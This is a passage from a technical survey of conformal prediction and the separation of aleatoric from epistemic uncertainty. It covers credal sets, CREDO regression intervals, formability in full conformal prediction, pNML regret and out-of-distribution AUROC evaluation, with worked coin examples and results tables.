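Javanmardi and colleagues call a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution. If the credal set is valid at every input, Bernoulli prediction sets have conditional coverage without calibration, and no other rule that achieves coverage under every distribution in the credal set has a smaller expected size. Removing distributions from the credal set removes constraints, so the expected size cannot increase. If only one distribution remains, the expected size is the same as for randomised APS.

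Applying APS to the ensemble's average can produce a larger prediction set when the credal set is smaller. In one of the paper's examples with three labels, a smaller credal set reduced the expected size of the Bernoulli set from 2.49 to 2.28 labels but increased that of the APS set from 2.00 to 2.23.

### Equal sizes for knowledge and ignorance

Reducing ignorance never makes a Bernoulli prediction set larger, but it doesn't always make the set smaller. For a coin known to be fair and a 90% target, the inclusion probabilities b₁ and b₂ must satisfy 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₂ ≥ 0.9, so their sum must be at least 1.8. If nothing is known about the coin, the credal set includes a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Each label must then have an inclusion probability of at least 0.9, so the minimum sum is again 1.8.

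| What is known about the chance of heads | Inclusion probability, heads | Inclusion probability, tails | Expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Exactly 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

For the fair coin, other inclusion probabilities that add up to 1.8, such as 1 and 0.8, are equally good. If the 95% ranges from earlier serve as the credal sets, the coin with 10,000 tosses and the coin with no tosses both get an inclusion probability of 0.9 for each label. In both cases, the user sees {heads, tails} 81% of the time, a single label 18% of the time and an empty set 1% of the time.

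This follows from the linear program's duality, which makes the optimal size for a credal set equal to the largest size that any one of its members would need on its own. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.7 and 0.95, for example, the prediction set has to be as large as for a coin whose chance is known to be 0.7. Every credal set therefore needs a prediction set of the same expected size as some fully known distribution does, so no formula can convert size into an amount of ignorance.

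Ignorance does increase set size in some cases. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.95 needs a set about half as large as someone who knows nothing. But a user who wants the epistemic part has to look at the credal set itself, whose entropy range is zero for the coin known to be fair and 1 bit for the unknown coin. These numbers are meaningful only if the credal set is valid.

### When the credal set may be wrong

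An ensemble's credal set is not guaranteed to be valid. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore replace the 1 − α in the constraints with an adjustable level λ. They set λ by conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to limit errors other than missed labels. Here, an error is an input for which the prediction set has less than 1 − α coverage. They choose the smallest λ for which at least ⌈(1 − β)(n + 1)⌉ of the n calibration inputs have at least 1 − α coverage.

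With α = β = 0.1, a new input has at least a 90% chance of getting a set with at least 90% coverage. Unlike a marginal guarantee, this guarantee limits the share of inputs with too little coverage. But it ensures marginal coverage of only 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and it is still an average over inputs, so the tenth of inputs with too little coverage could all belong to the same group of patients.

Each calibration example needs a label distribution, usually the votes of many annotators, because a single label is not enough to determine whether a set has 90% coverage at that input. Training still needs only ordinary labels.

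Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and two smaller datasets, ChaosNLI and QualityMRI. For each pair of sentences in ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Several radiologists rated the quality of the 310 medical scans in QualityMRI. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 networks, dropped the eight whose predictions were furthest from the average, and used the other 12 as the credal set. The table gives the share of test inputs with at least 90% coverage, followed by the average set size.

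| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | ChaosNLI (3 labels) | QualityMRI (2 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli sets, no calibration | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| Bernoulli sets, calibrated on single labels | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 2.35 | 77%, 1.81 |
| Bernoulli sets, calibrated on label distributions | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |
| APS on the average prediction, calibrated on label distributions | 90%, 1.40 | 91%, 2.39 | 94%, 1.93 |

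Without calibration, 48% of CIFAR-10 images had too little coverage. A credal set that contains the annotators' distribution guarantees enough coverage, so at least 48% of the credal sets did not contain it. Some may have missed it only slightly. If all 12 networks are certain that an image shows a cat, "cat" gets an inclusion probability of 0.9, and one dissenting vote out of 50 lowers coverage to 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%. Even so, the difference between the networks' predictions and the annotators' votes could not be detected from the networks' agreement.

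Calibrating on label distributions corrected the coverage by raising λ for every input. It left the ensemble's credal sets unchanged, so the accuracy of an epistemic part calculated from them did not change.

APS on the average prediction did just as well when calibrated the same way, and its sets were the same size or slightly smaller. The credal sets therefore brought no clear benefit on familiar data. The paper also compares the two methods on corrupted photographs, where ignorance should matter more.

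### Calibrating the credal set itself

If the credal set needs to contain the true distribution, one can calibrate it directly. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies conformal prediction to label distributions instead of labels. In one version, the score is the total variation distance between the predicted distribution and the annotators' distribution, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any group of labels. Calibration uses these distances to set a radius r, and the credal set contains every distribution within r of the prediction. If the data are exchangeable, this set contains the annotators' distribution with probability at least 1 − α, on average over inputs.

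Calibrating the radius on the distance between the predicted and true distributions removes one of the two ways an ordinary threshold mixes noise with model error, because this distance depends only on the model's error. If every label is a fair coin flip and the model predicts (0.5, 0.5), every distance is zero and so is the radius. The credal set then contains only (0.5, 0.5), which correctly represents all the uncertainty as aleatoric.

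In practice, votes only approximate the true distribution, and their random variation brings noise back into the radius. The table shows the results for different numbers of tosses per calibration coin, with the same perfect predictor, a large calibration set and a 90% target.

| Tosses per calibration coin | Radius | Credal set for the chance of heads | Lowest entropy | Entropy range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
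| 1 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.96 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With one label per input, all of the coin's randomness appears to be ignorance. Javanmardi and colleagues also found in experiments on simulated data that the threshold shrinks as the number of labels per input grows from 1 to 100. They prove a guarantee for the true distribution when one can bound the effect of annotation noise on the scores, but say that how to choose suitable bounds in practice is still an open problem.

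The other kind of mixing remains even with perfect label distributions, because one radius applies to every input. The model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for both the coin with 10,000 tosses and the coin with no tosses, so both get the same credal set. The radius is a useful measure of how wrong the model tends to be across all inputs, but it does not show which inputs have high epistemic uncertainty.

Javanmardi and colleagues separate the two uncertainties by taking the lowest entropy in the credal set as the aleatoric part and the entropy range as the epistemic part. But this split depends heavily on the prediction itself. With a radius of 0.1, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an aleatoric part of 0.97 bits and an epistemic part of 0.03 bits. For a prediction of (0.95, 0.05), the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.61 bits. The apparent epistemic uncertainty is about 20 times as large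 for the second prediction, although calibration allowed for the same error in both cases.

If the credal set contains the true distribution, the aleatoric uncertainty, measured by that distribution's entropy, lies between the lowest and highest entropy in the set. The lower bound may be far below the actual value.

The paper also describes an adaptive version, which includes the distributions to which a second-order predictor assigns relatively high likelihood. In three examples from ChaosNLI with an 80% target, its credal sets contained 6%, 47% and 8% of all possible distributions, compared with 24%, 33% and 31% for the total variation version. The adaptive sets can reflect differences in epistemic uncertainty, but only if the second-order predictor does. Calibration guarantees average coverage, but it doesn't ensure that the inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty get the larger sets.

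Bernoulli prediction sets built from credal sets with a fixed radius provide a real example of equal sizes. On QualityMRI, Javanmardi and colleagues lowered the target for the credal sets from 90% to 80% and then 70%, which reduces the radius. The prediction sets averaged 1.80 labels each time. Since 1.8 is the largest possible size with two labels and a 90% target for the prediction sets, practically every credal set must have included an even split between the two labels.

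On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced the average set size from 6.55 labels to 1.72 and then 1.18, although the model and its knowledge stayed the same. A likely reason is that, at the 90% target, a minority of badly predicted images determined the radius for all the others.

### Credal regions for ambiguous labels

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, make a stronger claim, that their credal sets disentangle aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They also calibrate on label distributions, but with a different score. For a candidate distribution λ₁, …, λ_K and predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the score is

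λ₁p₁ + … + λ_Kp_K,

and the credal region contains every distribution whose score reaches a calibrated threshold. Higher scores here mean a better fit.

The region contains the true label distribution with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration data record the true label distributions accurately. With a limited number of annotators, the guarantee applies to the distribution obtained by combining their opinions, which equals the true one only in the limit of many faithful annotators.

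They illustrate the separation with two dermatology cases, where the label is low, medium or high risk. Using the same entropy split, they report zero aleatoric uncertainty for both cases, and epistemic uncertainty of 1.091 and 0.991 bits. They explain that the aleatoric part is zero because both regions include the distribution that makes "medium" certain. More data might show that this distribution is correct, so all of the uncertainty could be reducible.

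But the aleatoric part is zero for every input, not just these two. The score is a weighted average of the predicted probabilities, so it is highest when all the weight is on the label with the largest probability. Every nonempty region therefore includes the distribution that makes this label certain, so the lowest entropy in the region is zero. Because the aleatoric part never varies, users cannot use it to identify ambiguous cases.

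This can be misleading, as the fair coin example shows. If every input is a fair coin and the model predicts (0.5, 0.5), every candidate distribution and every calibration example has a score of 0.5. The region then contains all distributions over heads and tails, so the split assigns 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty to a coin whose chances are known exactly. With total variation distance and the same data, the credal set contained only the correct distribution.

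Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate whether total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts, and leave the choice of measures to future work. A different measure could give a non-zero aleatoric part in some cases, but for the fair coin it would still be computed from a region that excludes nothing.

### CREDO: credal intervals for regression

Cabezas and colleagues developed CREDO for regression. It reports an epistemic part alongside every interval and needs only ordinary outcomes for calibration.

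1. Fit a model that gives many plausible versions of the outcome's distribution at each input. Each version has its own estimates of the 5% and 95% quantiles.
2. Discard the most extreme estimates, a share γ/2 of the lowest lower quantiles and the same share of the highest upper ones.
3. Form an envelope from the lowest remaining lower quantile, ℓ(x), to the highest remaining upper quantile, u(x).
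4. Calibrate the envelope as in CQR, by finding a threshold t from the distances between outcomes and the envelope. The final interval runs from ℓ(x) − t to u(x) + t.

The method then divides the width into three parts. The aleatoric part is the distance between a version's two quantiles, averaged over the versions. The epistemic part is how much wider the envelope is than that average. The rest, 2t, is the calibration correction.

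Suppose every version gives an interval of width 10, but its location varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2. With γ = 0.1, the envelope has a width of 16.6, so the aleatoric part is 10 and the epistemic part is 6.6. If the correction t is −1, the final width is 14.6. The correction is the same for every input and belongs to neither part, although it may compensate for errors in both.

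The epistemic part also depends on γ. With γ = 0.75, it would be only 1.3 in this example, although the versions disagree just as much. CREDO's adaptive variant chooses γ from the distance between an input and its neighbours in the training data. With the paper's default settings, γ is about 0.43 for an input at the median distance and 0.27 for one at the 95th percentile. The epistemic parts would then be 3.2 and 4.4, purely because the second input is more isolated.

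Cabezas and colleagues found that the epistemic share of the envelope tended to be larger for unusual inputs than for typical ones, most clearly on six of 12 datasets. But they used the adaptive variant, which enlarges the epistemic part for isolated inputs by design. They identified unusual inputs by a different method, but it was also based on isolation. The fixed variant would have better tested whether disagreement itself identifies ignorance.

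One simulation of CREDO isolates epistemic uncertainty better than the earlier EPICSCORE example. The noise is small and constant, so it cannot explain wider intervals in the gap in the middle, where only 1% of the data fall. CREDO's epistemic part peaked in the gap and at the edges of the data, while CQR's intervals stayed comparatively uniform.

On the 12 real datasets, all with a 90% coverage target, CREDO also did well on unusual inputs. The table compares the adaptive variant with CQR on six of these datasets. The width ratio again compares unusual inputs with ordinary ones.

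| Dataset | Width ratio, CREDO | Width ratio, CQR | Coverage of unusual inputs, CREDO | Coverage of unusual inputs, CQR | Interval score, CREDO | Interval score, CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1.15 | 0.83 | 92% | 87% | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| Student achievement | 0.99 | 0.90 | 87% | 79% | 975 | 1,008 |
| Red wine quality | 1.25 | 0.88 | 90% | 82% | 2.66 | 2.98 |
| Power plant output | 1.05 | 0.88 | 91% | 85% | 17.7 | 15.3 |
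| Superconductors | 1.09 | 1.14 | 91% | 87% | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| Wave energy | 1.25 | 1.16 | 84% | 85% | 86,700 | 126,700 |

CREDO usually widened its intervals more for unusual inputs and covered them better. By the authors' count, the adaptive variant had or tied for the best interval score on nine of the 12 datasets. But CREDO used a neural network, while CQR and the other methods in the comparison used gradient-boosted trees. Some of the differences, including the large one on wave energy, may come from the model rather than the credal envelope. A comparison with CQR based on the same network would settle this.

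Cabezas and colleagues prove that CREDO's intervals approach the correct ones as data accumulate, if the model class contains the true distribution of outcomes and the plausible versions of the model converge on it. The epistemic part of the interval and the calibration correction then shrink to zero, leaving only the part due to noise. The theorem does not establish how large the epistemic part should be before the intervals converge, which is when a user would want to know its size.

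The network in the experiments may not meet the theorem's conditions either. Its versions are made by randomly switching off 30% of its units, and their predictions could keep differing no matter how much data there is. How much they differ depends partly on that percentage, which the researchers chose.

Like CLEAR, CREDO would treat an error shared by all the versions as aleatoric. Its epistemic part would therefore be close to zero in the world with an unused feature and plenty of data.

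## What the gap between full and split conformal sets reveals

Split conformal prediction fits the model once, so the set at an input cannot depend on how much another example there would change the model. Full conformal prediction refits the model with the new input included, so its sets can depend on this. It can therefore bring epistemic uncertainty into the set without an ensemble or second-order predictor.

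### Refitting the model for every candidate label

Full conformal prediction uses all n labelled examples for both training and calibration. For a new input, it tests each candidate label c as follows.

1. Add the new input to the n examples, as if c were its label.
2. Refit the model on all n + 1 examples.
3. Compute the scores of all n + 1 examples with the refitted model.
4. Keep c if its conformal p-value is above α.

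The new input has to be part of the training data because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. If the model were trained on only the n labelled examples, the new example's score would tend to be too high compared with theirs. When c is the true label, all n + 1 examples are exchangeable and the model treats them alike, so the usual coverage guarantee holds. The refits with wrong labels affect the size of the set but not its coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction is the special case where the score ignores the added example.

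The disadvantage of full conformal prediction is that it refits the model for every candidate label of every test input, so ten labels and 1,000 test images require 10,000 refits. *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) shows how to bound the full conformal set without refitting for every label when one example can change the model's predictions only slightly. Full conformal sets differ most from split conformal sets when a single example can change the predictions a lot.

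### How a refit widens an interval

Suppose a regression model predicts the outcome for each group of inputs by averaging the group's past outcomes. If a group has m examples and we add a candidate y, the average moves towards y. The candidate's residual shrinks from |y − f(x)| to

|y − f(x)| / (1 + 1/m).

A residual of 10 shrinks to 9.5 in a group with 20 examples and to 5 in a group with one. If the threshold is 8.2 and the refit barely changes it, the interval extends 8.6 units to either side of the prediction for the first group and 16.4 for the second. Plain split conformal prediction with the same threshold would use 8.2 for both.

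The same formula holds for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, with 1/m replaced by the input's leverage. Leverage measures how strongly an outcome at x would shift the prediction at x, and it is high where similar training inputs are scarce. In Bayesian linear regression, leverage is proportional to the variance in the prediction that comes from uncertainty about the coefficients. It does not depend on the outcomes, so noise at x does not raise it. But the threshold still depends on noise, so the width of a single interval reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

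*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network once and estimates the result of each refit. With a 90% coverage target, its intervals averaged 1.59 in width on a yacht dataset with 308 examples, compared with 2.55 for split conformal prediction, which had to reserve half of the training data for calibration. The approximation has no exact coverage guarantee, and its coverage on a protein dataset was 87.5%. On a large dataset from Facebook, its intervals were wider than the split ones (18.4 compared with 16.4). *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) cites an earlier finding that full and split intervals are often very similar.

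### Formability and posterior variance

Zargarbashi and colleagues study when full conformal sets are larger than split ones and what the difference shows about the model. They define the formability of a label c at an input x as the rise in its predicted probability when the model also trains on x with the label c:

Φ_c = (probability of c after adding x with label c) − (probability of c before).

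Under Bayesian training, formability has an exact relationship to epistemic uncertainty. Let p be the probability that a plausible model gives to c at x. It varies between models, and its average w = E[p] is the predicted probability of c. When we observe the label c at x, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each model by its p and divides by w, so that the weights again add up to one. The new average is therefore

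E[p × p] / w = E[p²] / E[p].

Subtracting the old average gives the formability:

Φ_c = E[p²]/w − w = (E[p²] − w²)/w = Var(p)/w.

The posterior variance of a label's probability therefore equals its earlier probability times its formability, Var(p) = wΦ_c. Another example labelled c shifts weight to the models that gave c a high probability, so it can change the prediction only if the plausible models disagree about c.

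For the two coins from earlier, the formula gives the same posterior variances as before, but calculates them from a change in a first-order prediction. For the coin with no tosses and a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. One head raises it to 2/3, so the formability is 1/6 and the variance is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, or 0.083. For the coin with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, one more head raises the probability from 1/2 to 5,002/10,003, so the formability is about 0.00005 and the variance about 0.000025.

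Adding wΦ_c over all labels gives the total posterior variance at the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues use this sum, the formability variance, to measure epistemic uncertainty.

### Three reasons for a difference in set size

A label enters a LAC set if its predicted probability is at least the cut-off. Zargarbashi and colleagues divide the change from split to full conformal prediction into three parts.

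1. The model also trains on the calibration examples, which usually improves it. This changes both the label's probability and the cut-off.
2. Training on the new input with the candidate label raises that label's probability. This pull is the formability.
3. The same training step changes the scores of the calibration examples, which can move the cut-off again.

The table shows made-up numbers for the same wrong label at two inputs, one with many labelled examples nearby and one with almost none.

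| Data used to fit the model | Cut-off | Label's probability, many examples nearby | Label's probability, few examples nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set only (split) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Training and calibration sets | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Both sets and the input with this label (full) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Split conformal prediction excludes the label at both inputs. Full conformal prediction includes it only at the input with too few nearby examples to counteract the effect of training on that label. But full conformal prediction's better-trained model also lowers the probability of the wrong label and raises the cut-off, so a wrong label that barely entered the split set could drop out of the full one.

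Under Bayesian training, each calibration example's probability changes by its posterior covariance with the candidate label's probability, divided by w. For an isolated input, this covariance is small, so adding the input barely moves the cut-off. As calibration data accumulate, the plausible models converge and both the pull and the movement of the cut-off approach zero, leaving only the benefit of the better-trained model.

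Zargarbashi and colleagues observed the pull in a simulation with three overlapping classes, 42 calibration examples and three training examples per class. At an input within a cluster of examples, the wrong labels had a formability of at most 0.13. At an isolated input, every label had a formability of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full conformal set included all three.

### How the gap changes on CoraML and CIFAR-10

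They then compared the average sizes of full and split LAC sets, at a 90% coverage target, on two real datasets, CoraML and CIFAR-10. CoraML is a citation network of research papers, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small classifier on 512 features from a pretrained image network.

With few calibration examples, full conformal sets were larger than split ones, even though full conformal prediction fits the model on more data. The gap narrowed as the calibration set grew, and eventually the full sets became smaller than the split ones. This reversal was clearer on CIFAR-10, which Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. The gap also narrowed with more training data and when the features were compressed, to as few as 16 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and eight for CoraML.

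All three changes leave the model with less freedom at a given input, which fits their explanation. The effect of the number of features agrees with Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point that a model with more features needs more data to fit. But compressing the features also removes information about the labels, so this comparison does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

Full and split conformal sets both reached the coverage target, as expected. The intermediate model, fitted to the training and calibration sets but not to the test input, does not give valid sets. Its coverage was about 57% on CoraML with 50 calibration examples and about 49% on CIFAR-10 with 100. Full conformal prediction avoids this overfitting by adding the test input to the training data.

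The result also depends on the score. With APS, split conformal sets were smaller than full conformal sets at every combination of training and calibration size, although the gap again shrank as data were added. The point where the two methods give equal set sizes under LAC is therefore not a general sign that the model has learned enough.

### Why the gap is a poor measure

The size gap at a single input loses most of the information in formability because each label is either in the set or out of it. The two coins are an example, if we assume that the refits do not change the cut-off.

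| | Coin with 10,000 tosses | Coin with no tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each label before refitting | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each label after refitting on it | 0.50005 | 0.67 |
| Split and full set sizes, cut-off 0.30 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Split and full set sizes, cut-off 0.60 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

With a cut-off of 0.30, the gap is zero for both coins, even though their formabilities differ by a factor of more than 3,000. With a cut-off of 0.60, the gap identifies the untossed coin. The cut-off depends mostly on other inputs, so whether the gap reflects ignorance about the coin depends partly on what else happens to be in the dataset.

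The gap can also be zero when the pull adds one wrong label and the better-trained model removes another. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the gap identified misclassified examples poorly on image, graph and language tasks. They recommend using the formability variance directly.

### Changing the two uncertainties separately

A simulation with the same three classes tests whether formability responds only to epistemic uncertainty. The researchers know how the labels are generated, so they can calculate how random the label is at any input. They scale this randomness from 0, when the input determines the label, to 1, when all three classes are equally likely. They also scale softmax entropy so that it equals 1 when the model gives all three classes the same probability.

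The first test is the earlier one in which the clusters move towards an input at the centre. The three labels were almost equally likely at that input throughout, with a randomness of at least 0.976, so only epistemic uncertainty changed as more examples gathered around the input. Average softmax entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.92, while the formability variance fell from 0.276 to 0.061.

In the second test, the clusters stayed in place and the input moved from the centre through one cluster and far out the other side.

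| Position of the input | Randomness of the label | Softmax entropy | Formability variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the three clusters | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Centre of one cluster | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Far beyond that cluster | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Softmax entropy is high in the first row because the label is random, and in the last row because the model has no data there. Formability variance is more than twice as high in the last row as in the first. It is not close to zero in the first row, but the model didn't have many examples there either.

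These tests are good evidence that formability can respond to ignorance when entropy does not. But they use a small model whose refits can be solved exactly, and each result averages only five simulated datasets. This model's predictions are also flat far from the data, whereas many classifiers make confident predictions there, which is a harder case for formability.

### Detecting errors on familiar data

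Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how well formability variance ranks misclassified examples above correctly classified ones on real data. On images and graphs, it was close to the best of the established measures, including ensembles and softmax entropy. It stayed among the best when the number of labelled examples ranged from 50 to 1,600 on CoraML and from 50 to 3,000 on CIFAR-10.

This does not show that formability isolates epistemic uncertainty, because noise causes errors too. To reduce this problem, the researchers grouped 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by how much human annotators disagreed about them. Formability variance performed nearly as well as the best measures within each group, so its success did not come merely from separating clear images from ambiguous ones. All the measures generally became less accurate as disagreement increased. When people label an image almost at random,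 an error on it is partly due to chance, which no measure of epistemic uncertainty can predict.

Formability may also have an advantage over the Laplace approximation, which estimates posterior variance from models close to the fitted one. Quite different parameters may fit the data nearly as well but predict another label. Refitting on that label can move the model to those parameters, which the Laplace approximation ignores. An ensemble can find them only if one of its members happens to reach them.

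### The older regret measure

Measuring uncertainty by refitting on every label is an older idea. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, apply predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) to neural networks. They compare a predictor with an imaginary "genie" that knows the new input's true label but is limited to the same class of models. The genie chooses the model that best fits the training data together with the new input and that label.

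The real predictor does not know the label, so it refits on each candidate in turn and records the probability p′_c that the refitted model gives to that candidate. These probabilities usually add up to more than one, since each comes from a model that has just trained on its own label. Dividing them by their sum gives the pNML prediction. The logarithm of the sum is the regret,

Γ = log(p′₁ + … + p′_K),

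which is how much larger the predictor's logarithmic loss is than the genie's, whichever label is true.

Regret also distinguishes the coins. For the coin with no tosses, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of 1 after one head, and tails a probability of 1 after one tail. These probabilities sum to 2, so the regret is 1 bit. For the coin with 10,000 tosses, both refitted probabilities are barely above one half, so the regret is about 0.00014 bits.

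Bibas and colleagues refitted the last layers of a network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92% of all test images correctly, and 99% of the roughly 70% with the lowest regret. In another experiment, they replaced some training labels with random ones, and average regret rose from 0.49 with no random labels to 0.81 with 20% and about 0.9 with 40% or more. Regret in a real network can therefore rise with label noise, but it need not be measuring that noise, because noisy labels also make the correct ones harder to learn.

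Since p′_c is the original probability plus the formability, Zargarbashi and colleagues write the regret as log(1 + Σ Φ_c). Their own measure, Σ wΦ_c, also sums the formabilities but weights each by the label's original probability, which can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose a network gives the tractor from earlier the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and refitting raises the first to 0.99 and each of the others to 0.70. At a second input, refitting raises all four probabilities from 0.25 to 0.35.

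| | Confident prediction, easily changed | Flat prediction, harder to change |
|---|---|---|
| Formability variance | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Regret | 1.6 bits | 0.5 bits |

Formability variance is higher for the flat prediction, while regret is higher for the tractor. The variance of a probability with mean w can't exceed w(1 − w), so it must be small when the average prediction is confident, even if one example could easily change that prediction. This may be why Zargarbashi and colleagues found formability better at detecting errors on familiar data and regret better on out-of-distribution data.

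Later versions of regret take much less computation. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies the method to a single layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a formula for the best last-layer update for each label, so no refitting is needed.

### Cost and assumptions

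Zargarbashi and colleagues consider the computation required for refitting the main limitation of formability. A problem with 1,000 classes requires 1,000 refits for every input. In their image experiments, they kept the pretrained network fixed and refitted only a small classifier on top of it. This limits the measure to uncertainty about the classifier, because the features never change.

The lemma also assumes exact Bayesian training, but the researchers fine-tune one network, which gives a single set of parameters instead of a posterior distribution. They assume that each refit finds the best parameters. A refit that stops too early would make the model appear harder to change than it is. They analyze set sizes only for the LAC score and leave open the case of APS, where a refit can also change the order of the labels.

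The language-model tests used multiple-choice questions with four options and approximated each refit more roughly, with a single update to a small set of added parameters. Formability variance was competitive with many other measures at detecting errors, but softmax entropy did better. The researchers suspect that the approximation was too inaccurate, but the result could also reflect a weakness of formability itself.

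### Consequences for the mixing argument

Zargarbashi and colleagues present the size gap as directly connected to posterior variance. This is compatible with the argument that set size cannot separate the two uncertainties, because that argument applies only to a single fitted predictor and threshold. Full conformal prediction refits the predictor for each candidate label, so two inputs with the same original prediction can get different sets. The results confirm the argument for split conformal prediction, because the information that distinguishes the two coins becomes available only after refitting.

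Set size alone does not measure epistemic uncertainty in full conformal prediction either. Both labels can enter the set because the outcome is random, because the model changes easily when refit, or both. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the model's predicted probabilities before and after each refit.

Even exact formability covers only uncertainty about which model in the chosen class is best. In both the earlier world with an unused feature and the world with noise, a model trained on plenty of data would barely change after one more example, so formability would be close to zero. Yet a richer class of models could remove all of the uncertainty in the world with the unused feature.

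## Tests on out-of-distribution data

Researchers often test a measure of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for images from an unfamiliar source than for images like those in the training data. They can apply this test to set size, summaries of p-values, credal sets and ensembles. A measure can do well on the test without representing ignorance.

### How the standard test works

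*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train a model on one of two datasets that have no labels in common. They then compute an uncertainty score for held-out examples from that dataset and for examples from the other, and check how well the score separates the two groups.

The usual summary is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD example has a higher score than a random familiar one. Ties count as half:

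AUROC = P(U′ > U) + ½ P(U′ = U),

where U′ is the score of the OOD example and U is the score of the familiar one. Suppose four familiar images have set sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 2, and four OOD images have set sizes of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Of the 16 possible pairs, the OOD image has the larger set in ten and an equally large set in five. The AUROC is therefore 12.5/16, or 78%.

AUROC depends only on how a score orders the examples, so multiplying all scores by ten would not change it. Ties move AUROC towards 50%, which puts set size at a disadvantage because it takes few distinct values.

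AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one. Researchers therefore often report AUROC together with the share of familiar examples that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD examples.

### Correcting for a finite test set

A measured AUROC is an estimate from a limited sample, so if the familiar test examples happen to have unusually low scores, the detector appears to raise fewer false alarms than it would in use. Novello and colleagues study this problem with label-free conformal p-values, like those in the outlier tests of Bates and colleagues. Such a p-value nearly equals the false-alarm rate measured when the new example's score is the threshold. If a share r of n reference examples score at least that high, the p-value is (nr + 1)/(n + 1).

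Flagging inputs with p-values of at most 0.1 limits the false alarm rate to 10% only on average over reference sets. The rate varies from one reference set to another, following a Beta distribution, just as coverage varies between calibration sets. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 reference examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

Novello and colleagues tested the predicted distribution of false-alarm rates on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They split its extra set of about 530,000 images into 53 groups of 10,000, used each group in turn as the reference set, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

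Their correction replaces each measured false-alarm rate with a more cautious one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference examples, the true rate is no higher than the corrected rate at any threshold. The AUROC computed from the corrected rates, which they call the conformal AUROC, is lower than the ordinary one.

A simpler bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a rough size for such a correction. With 5,000 familiar examples and δ = 0.1, the true false-alarm rate exceeds the measured one by at most 1.5 percentage points at every threshold. Correcting for this would lower the AUROC by at most 1.5 points. The correction does not account for the choice of OOD dataset, which can matter far more.

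Novello and colleagues also used OOD scores, which help to detect unfamiliar inputs, as nonconformity scores for ordinary prediction sets. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example's features are from a class average relative to their usual spread, produced better prediction sets than the classical softmax-based score.

### Set size and p-values on CIFAR-10

Chau and colleagues compared set size with their summaries of the p-values and with measures taken directly from the predicted probabilities. They used one ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 throughout. In each of ten random splits, they calibrated LAC on 5,000 clean test images and compared the other 5,000 with an equal number of shifted images.

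The shifted images came from four datasets. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of classes that are not in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which were compared with 2,000 clean photographs. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 types of corruption to the original photographs at five severities. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column is the average over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

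| Measure | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10.1 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 86.2% | 60.1% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 68.9% |
| Sum of all p-values except the largest | 86.1% | 59.8% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 68.8% |
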